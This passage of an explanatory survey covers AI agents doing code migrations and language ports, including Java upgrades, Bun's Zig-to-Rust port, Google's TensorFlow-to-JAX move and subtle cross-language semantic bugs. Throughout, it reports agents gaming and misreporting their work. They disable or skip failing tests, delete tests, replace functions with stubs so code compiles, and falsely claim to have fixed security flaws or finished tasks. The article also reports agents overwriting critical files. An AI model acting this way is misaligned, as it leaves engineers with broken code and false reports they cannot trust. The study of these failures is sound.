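Covey-Brandt reports that the new tests kept the intent of the old ones and their overall code coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage is limited evidence of intent, because a test can run every line of a component and check almost nothing about the result, and a model that has to make a test pass can do so by weakening it. A stronger check would be to introduce bugs into the components and see whether the old and new tests catch the same ones. Covey-Brandt does not mention such an experiment.

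### Java upgrades that only look finished

Researchers have studied upgrades from Java 8 more than most other migrations, because thousands of public projects still need them and building a project gives a quick first check of the upgrade. In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 300 relatively difficult projects to move to Java 17. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 97.67% of them to compile. When the projects also had to pass their tests, the figure fell to 71.67%.

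A project can run on Java 17 and still use old libraries, so Liu and colleagues also counted how many upgrades moved the project's libraries to their latest major versions.

| Method | Passes tests on Java 17 | Also uses latest libraries | Model calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite alone | 16.33% | 2.00% | 0 |
| Agent | 71.67% | 15.33% | 34 |
| Agent told to update libraries | Not tested | 45.67% | 49 |
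| Same agent with a tool for looking up versions | Not tested | 53.33% | 59 |
| Fixed tool updates libraries, then agent repairs the code | Not tested | 53.33% | 53 |

The basic agent scored 15.33% partly because its instructions did not mention libraries. The last two rows support Google's preference for combining methods. Using a fixed tool instead of an agent to look up version numbers cut model calls by 11% without lowering the success rate. The combined method succeeded on 72.79% of a sample from the full collection of 5,102 projects, which are easier on average.

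An agent can also pass the tests by interfering with them. May and colleagues counted an upgrade as successful only if the project compiled, passed its original tests and lost no more than five percentage points of test coverage. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.8% of the projects to compile and 63.2% to pass their tests, but only 52.3% met all three conditions. About one in six of the projects that passed their tests failed the coverage check. When they inspected 50 attempts, May and colleagues found that coverage drops above five points consistently came from shortcuts, such as deleting code or tests. Many shortcuts caused smaller drops, so the 52.3% may include projects where the model took shortcuts.

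They describe three upgrades in which the build passed although something was wrong:

- In DaisyDiff, two tests failed on Java 17. The agent changed the build settings so that they no longer ran.
- In native-lib-loader, a test depended on an internal detail of Java 8. The agent edited the test so that it skipped itself on newer versions.
- In ddd-leaven-v2, the program could not find a component that tracks the shipment of orders. The program caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test passed and the agent stopped there.

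In the last case, the test could not detect the failure. The agent did not tamper with anything, and a human engineer might have accepted the result too.

Liu and colleagues guard against shortcuts by requiring that test method names stay the same and the number of tests does not fall. This would catch a deleted test, but it could miss one that skips itself, because that test keeps its name and may still be included in the total. A coverage check is more likely to catch a skipped test.

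### Library upgrades in 2026

Many library upgrades need no agent. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested 307 upgrades meant to remove known security flaws. In 46.9% of cases, just changing the version number with the project's own package manager removed the flaw, and the project built and still passed every test it had passed before.

The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded in 59.6% of cases by itself and in 77.5% when given a security scan that named the version to install. A specialised agent from the security company Snyk succeeded in 90.2%. Snyk also ran the study, so there is reason for some caution about the comparison between products.

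The three agents Pasiunaite and colleagues tested scored almost the same, 93% to 94%, on whether the projects still installed, built and passed their tests. Those checks alone would have missed the differences between the agents, because the weaker ones often kept the project working by leaving the flawed version in place or choosing another flawed one. Claude Code without the scan failed 124 times, and in 70 of those cases it claimed to have fixed flaws that were still there.

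Luo and colleagues excluded the easy cases by collecting 203 real upgrades in which a bot had changed the version number and a person then had to repair the code. The best agent, GitHub's Copilot with GPT-5.5, solved 49.3% of them when judged by tests it had not seen. All ten combinations of agent and model failed on the same 65 tasks.

The most common problem, in 36.5% of failed attempts, was an incomplete migration. In one project, a library for GitLab, a service that hosts code, had widened its IDs from the general `int` type to 64 bits. Two agents changed the code that called the library, but left a helper function that converted the IDs back to the old type. Google's search for references is meant to prevent such omissions. Luo and colleagues wrote guidance for the best agent, telling it to read the library's migration notes, update affected code throughout the project and test the result.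 With this guidance, it solved 15% more tasks.

In 31.5% of failed attempts, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. ArcadeDB, a database, uses a query engine whose old version allowed adding one to the largest possible 64-bit integer, while the new version stops with an error. An agent could make the project compile and still fail the hidden test, which expected the error. Preserving behaviour is not always the goal of an upgrade. ArcadeDB's developers had accepted the engine's new behaviour, so a migration that reproduced the old result would have failed.

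### What makes a change easy

Local changes are easier because an agent has fewer places to overlook. In Luo and colleagues' study, the hidden tests differed from the old ones by an average of 37 lines in about two files for tasks that all four GPT-5.5 agents solved, and 76 lines in about four files for tasks that none of them solved. May and colleagues likewise found that success fell as projects grew and used more libraries. The Joda-Time migration was manageable in small groups of files for the same reason.

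A pipeline is worth building when the same change has to be made many times. When Airbnb's engineers solved a problem in a sample of ten files, they could apply the solution to every other file that was stuck in the same way. A team that needs a change only once has to do the same investigation for that one change.

Fast checks let an agent fail with little consequence. Airbnb could allow up to 100 attempts on a file because a program checked each one. But some effects of Google's two largest ID migrations might appear only in production, where every attempt carries a risk and results take time to arrive.

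The model also needs many examples in its training data. Gemini's training data covered both Joda-Time and java.time, so the engineers did not have to explain either. Gemini made a smaller share of the edits in Dart, which was less common in its training data, although the task was the same.

Major framework upgrades often lack the first of these properties. In Pasiunaite and colleagues' tests, Claude Code with the scan completed 88% of minor upgrades and patches but only 61% of major ones. Every agent failed on 23 upgrades, most of them to major versions of Java frameworks such as Spring. Of the 189 smaller upgrades, 10 broke the build or the tests for at least one agent.

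Replacing one framework with another is harder still. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving Java applications between Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. On the larger applications, the strongest agent's code compiled 87% of the time, but the applications started only 40% of the time and passed 12.2% of the behavioural tests, counting those that did not start as zero. Only one of the 204 migration tasks, large and small, produced a fully equivalent program. These agents used models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

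This is partly because a framework does work that does not appear in the application's own code. One of the applications defines its database access in three lines, because Spring generates the queries from the method names. The Jakarta version needs a 14-line class with handwritten queries. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about how frameworks report errors and convert the values that users send. In its broader set of migrations, which also includes ports, 252 of 520 attempts completed the move but changed the program's behaviour.

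## How agents translate a program into another language

For decades, engineers have ported code with transpilers, programs that apply hand-written rules, which have to cover an entire language. Early transpilers adapted code for the Intel 8080 processor to the 8086. Agents write far more readable translations, but they also make mistakes that a transpiler would not. Most of the work in a modern port therefore goes into preparation, checking and repair.

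### From fixed rules to repair loops

C2Rust, which the companies Galois and Immunant have developed for more than a decade, parses a C file into a syntax tree, converts the tree into its Rust counterpart and prints the result. According to Galois' *C2Rust*, it can translate most C modules into equivalent Rust. However, the output still handles memory as C does. C programs often find data by adding a number to a pointer, which is a location in memory, without checking that the new location belongs to the same data. Rust normally prevents such unchecked access, but allows it in code marked `unsafe`. C2Rust turns the C expression `ptr + n` into `ptr.offset(n as isize)` inside an unsafe function, so any memory bug in the original remains in the translation.

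*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) describes a C function that reads a domain name from a network packet. The function receives a pointer to the packet and, separately, the packet's length. An experienced Rust programmer would combine them in a slice, a type that stores the length with the data, so that reading past the end stops the program. C2Rust has no rule for this because C does not record that the two arguments belong together. A person or a language model can guess the connection from the names `packet` and `packetlen`. According to the C2Rust documentation, making the translated code safe and idiomatic takes manual effort.

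Models first learned such conventions from large collections of code. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) describes TransCoder, a Facebook model that translated single functions between C++, Java and Python. Few programs exist in matching versions in two languages, so the researchers trained it without paired examples. The model first learned to fill in words hidden from ordinary code, then to restore scrambled functions. In the last stage, called back-translation, it translated, for example, a real Python function into C++ and learned to recover the Python from its own imperfect C++.

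Earlier researchers had mostly scored translations by their resemblance to a reference text. Lachaux and colleagues instead tested whether functions translated by their model, TransCoder, returned the same outputs as the originals. From C++ to Java, 60.9% did, although only 3.1% matched the reference word for word. A commercial rule-based tool scored 61.0%. TransCoder's best score for this pair was 74.8%, counting a function as solved if any of 25 attempts passed the tests. When only the highest-confidence attempt out of ten counted, it scored 65.1%. The correct translation was often among the model's attempts but not ranked first, and tests could identify it.

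*Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) used tests to select better training examples. Later models could follow instructions, so researchers began to send errors back to them for repair. The gains were small at first, averaging 5.5% in *Lost in Translation* (2023), where prompts described what had gone wrong. *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (2024) made the feedback more specific by giving the model the failing test, the error message and the line to fix.

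Another source of feedback was a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (2024) used one to find inputs that made the old and new programs produce different outputs, and passed these inputs to the model. *RustMap* (2025) applied the loop to whole C projects, fixing compiler errors first and then tracing wrong outputs to the code responsible. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) ended the loop when the fuzzer found no difference within a time limit, though a longer run might have found one.

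### Preparing Bun's port

By 2026 agents could run such loops on very large programs. Bun's port from Zig to Rust is the best-documented example, and Anthropic has turned the method into a general guide. Zig, like C, requires programmers to free memory themselves. Bun had many leaks and crashes as a result, and Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.

A port needs tests that can run against both the old program and the new one. Bun already had such tests. They are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in. Anthropic advises teams to check their tests by running them on the old program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

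The preparation produced three things for the agents to work from:

- **A rulebook** lists the Rust equivalent of each Zig type and pattern. Sumner spent about three hours discussing these choices with Claude, which wrote them up.
- **A dependency map** records which files rely on which others, so that related files can go to the same agents in a sensible order. An ordinary script can produce it.
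- **A list of gaps** covers places where a translator needs information that the old code does not state. A Zig function may return memory that its caller has to free, with only a comment to say so. Rust needs to know which part of the program owns the memory and how long it stays valid.

To fill the gaps, agents examined every field of every data structure in Bun, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal. The results went into a table for the translating agents to consult, and Sumner read over the table and the rulebook.

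He then tried the rules on three of the 1,448 Zig files. According to Anthropic, one agent followed the rulebook, another translated the same files as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third wrote new rules based on the differences between the two translations. The trial exposed two problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole port. Anthropic recommends discarding the trial translations, since their purpose is to improve the rules.

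### Translating and repairing it

About 64 agents then worked at once, in four copies of the repository. One agent wrote each file, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for errors. One caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, Anthropic advises adding a rule and regenerating the affected files instead of patching them one by one.

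The first attempt to run this process on every file went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared a folder, and they interfered with each other when they used Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to set aside or discard unfinished work. Giving every agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead banned all Git commands except those that saved a specific file.

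He also barred the agents from running the compiler during translation because each run took minutes. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. Splitting the program into about 100 packages and removing their circular dependencies then revealed around 16,000 compiler errors. A script collected the errors for each package, and agents fixed them in parallel, again with two reviewers and another agent to apply corrections.

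When told to get every package to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do not do the original function's work. An unnoticed stub in untested code could therefore have reached users. The agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

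Once the code compiled, the agents tried to run `bun --version`, which only prints the version number. The program failed to link, meaning its compiled parts could not be combined into one file. Once it linked, it crashed on startup. The agents fixed the crashes in each of Bun's commands until Bun could run its own tests.

Running many of the tests together also brought down the machine several times, even after Sumner limited their memory and processor use. Some of them start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. After the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files were failing. Two days later, 23 were failing. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and on 14 May all six combinations of operating system and processor passed, with Windows the last to do so.

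| System | Test files | Tests | Individual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. He then merged the port, 11 days after it began.

### What the port cost and what remained unsafe

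Model usage is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion new ones, plus 72 billion that the system had stored from earlier requests. At Anthropic's public prices, the bill was $165,000, or 31 cents for each of Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. The port added just over a million lines, so the agents wrote nearly 700 tokens per added line. A line of code is usually closer to ten tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and rewriting.

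The bill does not include Sumner's time, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and adjusting their instructions. The port was also not ready for general release when he merged it. The team went through 11 rounds of security review, set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers and fixed 19 known regressions. Anthropic's Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, more than three months after the merge.

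When Sumner wrote his account in July, about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines were in unsafe blocks, a share he gives as about 4%. Most of these blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. The share should fall as the team tidies the code, but it cannot reach zero while Bun uses a JavaScript engine written in C++. A small share also does not guarantee a small risk, because a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory used by safe code. Engineers can at least use the `unsafe` label to see where to look, which they could not do in Zig.

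### Keeping the old structure or redesigning it

Bun's Rust code follows the Zig code closely, often function by function, so reviewers could compare the two side by side and engineers who knew the old program could find their way around the new one. But a faithful port also keeps weaknesses in the design, and Kelley (2026) says in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that code quality was Bun's main problem.

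Mike Krieger of Anthropic redesigned an internal tool when he moved it from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Agents looked for flaws in his rulebook, which was a design document and could not have been tested by comparing two translations line by line. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules and discarding the code after each of the first two runs. This would have been very wasteful with human programmers, but the main part of the port used only 27 million tokens. He judged the result by comparing its behaviour with the Python program's. The time needed to build the tool for one platform fell from about eight minutes to about two seconds.

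Redesign is harder to check in stages, because a half-finished program may not run. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, avoid this problem by dividing the work by feature. Their system, Reboot, translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Agents first remove features from the C program one or a few at a time. The simplest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can do little more than print text. Agents translate that version into Rust, then gradually restore the features, testing a complete program each time. They can reorganise the code while translating it. For example, mujs handles some errors by jumping out of several functions at once, while its Rust version returns an error from each function in turn.

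Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, for $460 to $1,780 each. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed one to 11 short interventions by a person. Its agents sometimes reported that they had finished while tests were still failing, so other agents checked their work before the system moved on.

All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62–92% of a separate set they had never seen. The original tests ran 74–88% of the lines in the C programs, so their coverage was not especially low. Bun's test suite is much larger, which should help, but Sumner reports no comparable score on unseen tests.

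### Porting one piece at a time

Sumner translated all of Bun at once because an incremental port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He had learned to avoid this when he ported another program by hand. GitHub instead ported its Copilot runtime incrementally.

Sartakov's port of iodine shows both the drawbacks and the benefits of temporary code. Iodine is a 12,500-line C program that carries internet traffic inside requests for domain names. Sartakov first ran it through C2Rust, which produced a working but ugly Rust program. Agents then rewrote this temporary code function by function, starting with functions that called no others. After each change, the program had to compile and carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds.

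The mixture of old and new code needed temporary adapters, which Sartakov later removed. C2Rust had also made a separate copy of each data type for every C file that used it, as many as six for one type, and Rust treated the copies as incompatible. A person had to merge them before the agents could continue.

Failures were easy to trace because the agents tested the program as they rewrote it, instead of rewriting everything first. In one case, Sartakov's system added three locks, which stop different parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The new version compiled and connected, but transferred nothing. The agents then added the locks one at a time, testing after each, and found two ways the program could end up waiting for itself forever.

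The whole port took 37 hours of a developer's time over four days. It removed C-style pointer arithmetic from 220 of the 319 places that had used it, and most of the remaining uses were where the program exchanges data with C. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, needed the fewest attempts. Sartakov takes this as evidence that the tests and the compiler matter more than the choice of model, though a single program is limited evidence.

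Ladybird's port was also incremental, but a person steered it much more closely. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The front end reads JavaScript, builds a syntax tree and produces bytecode, the compact instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling decided what to port, in what order and how the Rust code should look, and he directed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts. He then asked several models to look for mistakes. The port took about two weeks.

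Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytes as the C++ version. It did, with no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. Ladybird had turned the Rust version on by default on all platforms by the end of February 2026 (Ladybird, 2026).

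Willison (2026), commenting on the port under the same title, credits the test suite and the chance to compare against a trusted program. A front end also suits this kind of comparison because it turns text into bytecode without depending on a network or clock, and if the bytecode is identical, the rest of the engine runs as before. Most of Bun has no single output that engineers could compare in this way. To match the bytecode exactly, Kling had to copy even the way the C++ code assigned storage for temporary values, which made the Rust code awkward. He plans to simplify it once the C++ version is gone.

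### Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX

TensorFlow and JAX are both frameworks for building machine-learning models in Python. Moving between them doesn't change the language, but the code changes so much that Google's method resembles translation into another language. A TensorFlow layer stores and updates its own state, while in JAX the program has to pass the state in and collect the updated version. Google has thousands of models to move, which would take hundreds of engineer-years by hand.

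Single agents handled small models but not large ones. They invented functions that did not exist, lost track of the task and declared it finished after writing only a skeleton. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) adds that the agents sometimes overwrote critical files. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent usually got a model's layers right but often left out the loss functions, which measure the model's error during training, and the metrics engineers use to judge it.

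Google divided the work between three kinds of agent. A planner uses the code index Kythe to find everything a model depends on, then breaks the migration into steps of at most a few hundred lines, each with a condition for completion. An orchestrator groups the steps, assigns them and decides what to do when one fails. A coder writes, builds and tests the code. Whenever the coder reports that it has finished, the system prompts it to check its work against the task once more. The coder also writes a summary of each change for use in later steps.

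The agents receive written guidance that Google calls playbooks. One lists differences between the frameworks, such as settings that have the same purpose but different default values. Another covers YouTube's conventions, which Gemini worked out from two models that engineers had already migrated.

Nikolov and colleagues tested the system on six other YouTube models. For each, people wrote a checklist of what the new version should contain, and Gemini scored the JAX code against it without seeing the original. The table shows the average share of checklist items present, with two models in each size group.

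| Setup | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 63% | 41% | 16% |
| One agent with playbooks | 42% | 44% | 24% |
| Several agents, no YouTube playbook | 79% | 63% | 37% |
| Several agents with all playbooks | 89% | 83% | 62% |

The playbooks made no significant difference to a single agent overall, because about 3,000 extra lines of guidance were too much for it to handle. They helped once the orchestrator could choose which parts the coder needed. Still, the best setup missed more than a third of the items on the large models and took three to five times as long as a single agent.

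Engineers still saved time. One model that had taken about 16 hours to migrate by hand took two hours of review and correction, and another went from 32 hours to five. Google's claimed speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times comes from these two cases. Rogers and Ranganathan describe the same gain as cutting several months of work to a few weeks, but the two jobs Google timed were much smaller than that. For small open-source models, engineers estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because they spent much of the time they saved reading the generated code.

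The checklists measure whether the code is complete, not whether it is correct. In an example from Nikolov and colleagues, the TensorFlow version penalises large weights in one layer, while the JAX version applies the penalty to every parameter in the model and halves it. The JAX version would pass a checklist item that requires a penalty on large weights, but the two models would train differently.

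Running both versions on the same inputs would be a better test, but Nikolov and colleagues found this hard to do. Engineers have to copy the trained weights from one framework to the other, which can be as difficult as the migration itself, and small numerical differences are normal. The coder agents try such comparisons where they can. Rogers and Ranganathan describe a more demanding test, in which the system repeatedly adjusts an input to make the old and new layers disagree as much as possible. They say that this verifies equivalence mathematically, but the search can miss the input where the layers differ most.

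Comparing layers would also miss the faulty penalty, which affects only how the model learns. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a migration from TensorFlow to another framework, PyTorch, that includes training the new model at full scale and evaluating it. This is expensive, but it could reveal such an error.

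## Code that looks the same but behaves differently

Two languages can use the same notation for different operations. If a translator copies the notation, the new code compiles and reads like the original but gives a different answer for some inputs. The mistake is often in a single line, and a reviewer comparing the two versions sees the same notation in both.

### Integers and rounding

C and Python round differently when they divide integers. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 in C, which drops the fraction from −3.5, and −4 in Python, where floor division (`//`) rounds down. The remainders also differ, because the quotient times 2 plus the remainder must equal −7, so C's remainder is −1 and Python's is 1. A Python program can find the hour three hours before 1 a.m. with `(1 - 3) % 24`, which gives 22. The same expression in C gives −2, and a program that uses the result as an array position will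 read memory outside the array. Rabbi and colleagues call such failures silent, because the program runs without an error.

*Lost in Translation* recommends translating Python's `//` into a Java division followed by `Math.floor`, but this can give the wrong answer. If both numbers are integers, Java drops the fraction before `Math.floor` runs. In that case, `Math.floorDiv` gives the right answer.

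| Operation | One language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| −7 divided by 2 | C: −3 | Python `//`: −4 |
| Remainder of −7 divided by 2 | C: −1 | Python: 1 |
| Integer 2 to the power −1 | Fortran: 0 | Python: 0.5 |
| 2,147,483,647 + 1 | Java `int`: −2,147,483,648 | Python: 2,147,483,648 |
| Round 2.5 | Fortran `ANINT`: 3 | Python `np.round`: 2 |

Languages also differ in how they handle integers that grow too large. Python's integers expand as needed, Java's wrap around to negative values, and in C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour. By default, Rust stops the program in a debug build, which developers use for testing, but wraps the value around in a release build, which users run.

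C widens small integers before doing arithmetic on them, and a translator can easily miss this because it isn't written in the code. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives an example from FLOURINE, one of the eleven translation systems in the study. The C function packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting them 0, 8, 16 and 24 places. The Rust version shifted each byte before widening it, using an operation that leaves an eight-bit value unchanged when the shift is 8, 16 or 24, so it just added the bytes together. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returned 337 instead of 775,475,992.

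Even recent models have trouble with rounding. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, while NumPy, Python's main numerical library, rounds them to the nearest even number. Both turn 1.5 into 2, so a test that includes a half can still miss the difference. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the wrong rounding changed all three components of a dipole from −4 to 4 in Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials.

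Two Claude models translated 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or a related function, six times each. On average, Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and the newer Opus 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. Opus 5.5 also made a new mistake, `math.floor(x + 0.5)`. For a number just below 0.5, the addition can round up to 1, so the result is 1 instead of 0.

### A missing cent

COBOL programs usually store money in decimal fields with a fixed number of places. If a program divides 10.00 by three, stores the result in a field with two decimal places, and later multiplies it by three, it gets 9.99.

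| Step | COBOL, two decimal places | Floating point |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 / 3 | 3.33 | 3.3333333333333335 |
| The result times 3 | 9.99 | 10.00 |

By default, COBOL cuts off any digits that do not fit when it stores a value. If a program divides 10.00 by 3 and stores the result in a field with two decimal places, the field holds 3.33, and multiplying that by 3 gives 9.99. A port that uses floating-point numbers gives 10.00, which looks better but differs from the old system's answer. If another program books the leftover cent separately, the accounts no longer balance after the port.

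A port that switches to a decimal type also has to cut the share to two places at the point where the COBOL program stored it. Python's `Decimal` keeps 28 digits by default, so without that step the share times three comes to 9.999… and rounds to 10.00.

A mathematical proof that two programs are equivalent can also miss a one-cent difference. *IRONPROOF* (2026) translates COBOL into Python and uses a solver to check that the two are equivalent. The solver treats the numbers in both programs as exact fractions, so ten divided by three, times three, is ten in both, even if the COBOL program stores the quotient as 3.33 and gets 9.99. The proofs cover 606 of 2,345 programs, and the paper acknowledges that they do not rule out differences caused by truncation, rounding or overflow, which are the differences most likely to matter in a program that handles money.

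### Text and input

A C string is a series of nonzero bytes followed by a zero byte. Rust's standard string type accepts only valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding. In the older Latin-1 encoding, "é" is the single byte 233, which is not valid UTF-8 on its own. A C program can copy that byte from input to output. A Rust port that reads the input as a string gets an error, and crashes if the code assumes that reading always succeeds.

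Reading numbers causes similar problems. C's input functions skip leading spaces and stop at the first character that does not belong to the number, so when reading an integer they read " 12" as 12 and take 3 from "3.14". Rust's usual `parse` function rejects both. Hassnain found 57 defects in 36 of the 149 tested programs and libraries that a system called ACTOR had translated, and about half the defects concerned reading numbers. ACTOR had counted 26 of those 36 translations as correct. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the original C only in how they read numbers, and nine crashed on missing input or text that was not UTF-8.

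COBOL can read input by position. In an example from *SEDCoT* (2026), a record consists of a digit, one character to ignore and another digit. The model's C translation looks for two digits separated by optional spaces. Both read "3 5" correctly, but on "3,5" the C version stops at the comma and never reads the 5.

Some languages distinguish a missing value from an empty one. A C library for reading comma-separated files can report the middle field of `a,,b` as missing and the middle field of `a,"",b` as empty. GPT-4o translated the field into a Rust type that cannot represent a missing value, so the program receiving the fields could no longer distinguish the two.

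### Order, errors and memory between calls

Suppose a function `next()` returns 1 on its first call and 2 on its second. In Java, `next() - next()` is always −1, because Java evaluates the left side first. C leaves the order to the compiler, so the result can be −1 or 1. A Java port that returns −1 is a valid refinement of the C program, but users whose compiler had always produced 1 will see a change.

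Languages also report failure in different ways. C's `atoi` turns the text "abc" into 0, and the program continues. Python's `int("abc")` raises an exception, which ends the current function unless the code catches it. After being migrated from C to Python, a program that treated 0 as "no quantity given" would stop on an order form it used to accept.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of difference in two of the three translations they showed to be wrong. When memory runs out, the C function returns a null pointer, which its caller can check for, while the Rust version panics (stops with an error). The error in the third translation appears only with a string of more than four billion characters. Both versions store the string's length in a 32-bit integer, so a length of 2^32 + 3 becomes 3. The C version then copies three characters, but the Rust version goes through the whole string and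 panics when it runs past the end of its array.

If a Fortran function declares a local counter with a starting value of 0, the counter keeps its latest value between calls. A Python translation that sets the counter to 0 at the top of the function loses the count on every call. Dai and colleagues confirmed this defect by running both versions. They also note that the Fortran array section `a(1:-1)` is empty, whereas Python counts negative positions from the end of the array, so a direct translation selects some of the array's elements.

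### Four of Bun's 19 regressions

Bun's Rust port introduced 19 known regressions even though it had passed the whole test suite. Sumner attributes most of them to code that has the same syntax in Zig and Rust but a different meaning. He describes four in detail but does not explain why the tests missed them, though the conditions that triggered each one suggest an answer.

The first involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something expected to be true is false. In simplified form:

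```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insertStale(file) == index);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index);
```

In one migration from Zig to Rust, an assertion contained a call that added a file to the graph tracking which parts of a web page need reloading. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument and makes the call. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into other code, and in release builds the compiler removes the whole expression, including the call. The Rust line compiled because its types were correct, and tests on debug builds could not find the bug because the call still ran there. Release builds failed only in certain React projects, when a reloaded file went out of date. Developers of those projects saw live reloading break with the message "Cannot destructure property 'isLikelyComponentType' of 'k'".

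Another regression came from replacing a helper function that converts bytes into 16-bit units with a library function that seemed to do the same job. The Zig helper ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust function panics if the number of bytes is odd. The compiler could not catch the difference because the number of bytes is not part of the type. Tests with valid UTF-16 text would not have found it either, since such text always has an even number of bytes. When a program called `Blob.text()` on UTF-16 data with a leftover byte, Bun crashed instead of returning a string. The team restored the old behaviour by dropping the leftover byte before the conversion.

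The third regression combined a translation shortcut with an old bug. Bun stores long filenames in a shared list, which spills into extra blocks when it is full. Each block held 2,048 names in Zig, but the port used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The code compiled with either value, and a test would need an enormous project to reach the new limit.

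The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside an array. Rust keeps these checks in release builds, so Bun crashed where the Zig version would have written past the end of the array. The crash is a regression for users, but it is easier to diagnose than corrupted memory.

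The fourth regression affected coloured text in the terminal. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which resets the colour. In Zig, the compiler replaced these markers at compile time, before any values were in the message. Rust functions cannot take arguments that work this way, so the ported function inserted the values first and then searched the finished text, including the values, for markers. The port still compiled because the finished text was a valid argument.

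Most messages looked the same as before, but `bun update -i` prints package names as links, and a link ends with a backslash. The function treated this backslash as part of the marker that followed and printed the marker's "r" as text, so the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr". A test would have caught this only if it checked the exact text of a message containing a link. The team replaced the function with a macro, which can process the markers during compilation, as Zig did.

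### Which errors are most common

*Lost in Translation* was the first large attempt to count translation errors by cause. Its researchers gave seven models of 2023 code in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. GPT-4 did best, with an average success rate of 47.3%, and the others ranged from 2.1% to 14.5%. Eight people then spent 630 hours labelling 1,748 bugs in GPT-4's failed translations. They arrived at 15 categories in five groups:

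| Group | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Data types, reading input and formatting output | 33.5% |
| Differences in syntax and meaning between languages | 30.5% |
| Faulty logic and missing dependencies | 24.2% |
| Limits of the model | 6.6% |
| Other | 5.1% |

Most of the second group is code that breaks a rule of the new language, such as Go's ban on unused imports, and a compiler catches it. Incorrect operators, such as the wrong kind of division, are closer to the subject of this section but made up only 0.6% of all bugs. The share for reading input, 18.1%, is high partly because many samples were short exercises that read data from standard input.

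As models improve, the compiler doesn't catch a larger share of the remaining errors. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), fewer than 4% of the Java translations by the model Codestral failed to compile, but 6.8% failed while running and 12.5% failed their tests. Breaking the translation into several prompts reduced compilation errors but increased errors in behaviour.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) attributes 49.37% of the failures in single methods to static semantic errors, mostly functions with the wrong signature (name, arguments or return type). Logical errors account for 27.46%. The true share with faulty logic is probably higher, because the study counts a translation with several errors only under the most severe type and ranks logical errors as the least severe.

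Some mistakes don't come from differences between languages. *Kaizen* (2026) examined translations from CUDA, which runs on graphics processors, to OpenMP, which spreads work across processor cores. Two of its six error categories, dropped calculations and wrong loop limits, had no clear match in an earlier list of human-written bugs. Hassnain found similar mistakes. One Rust function ignored the argument for how many characters to copy, and a version of the `tail` command printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

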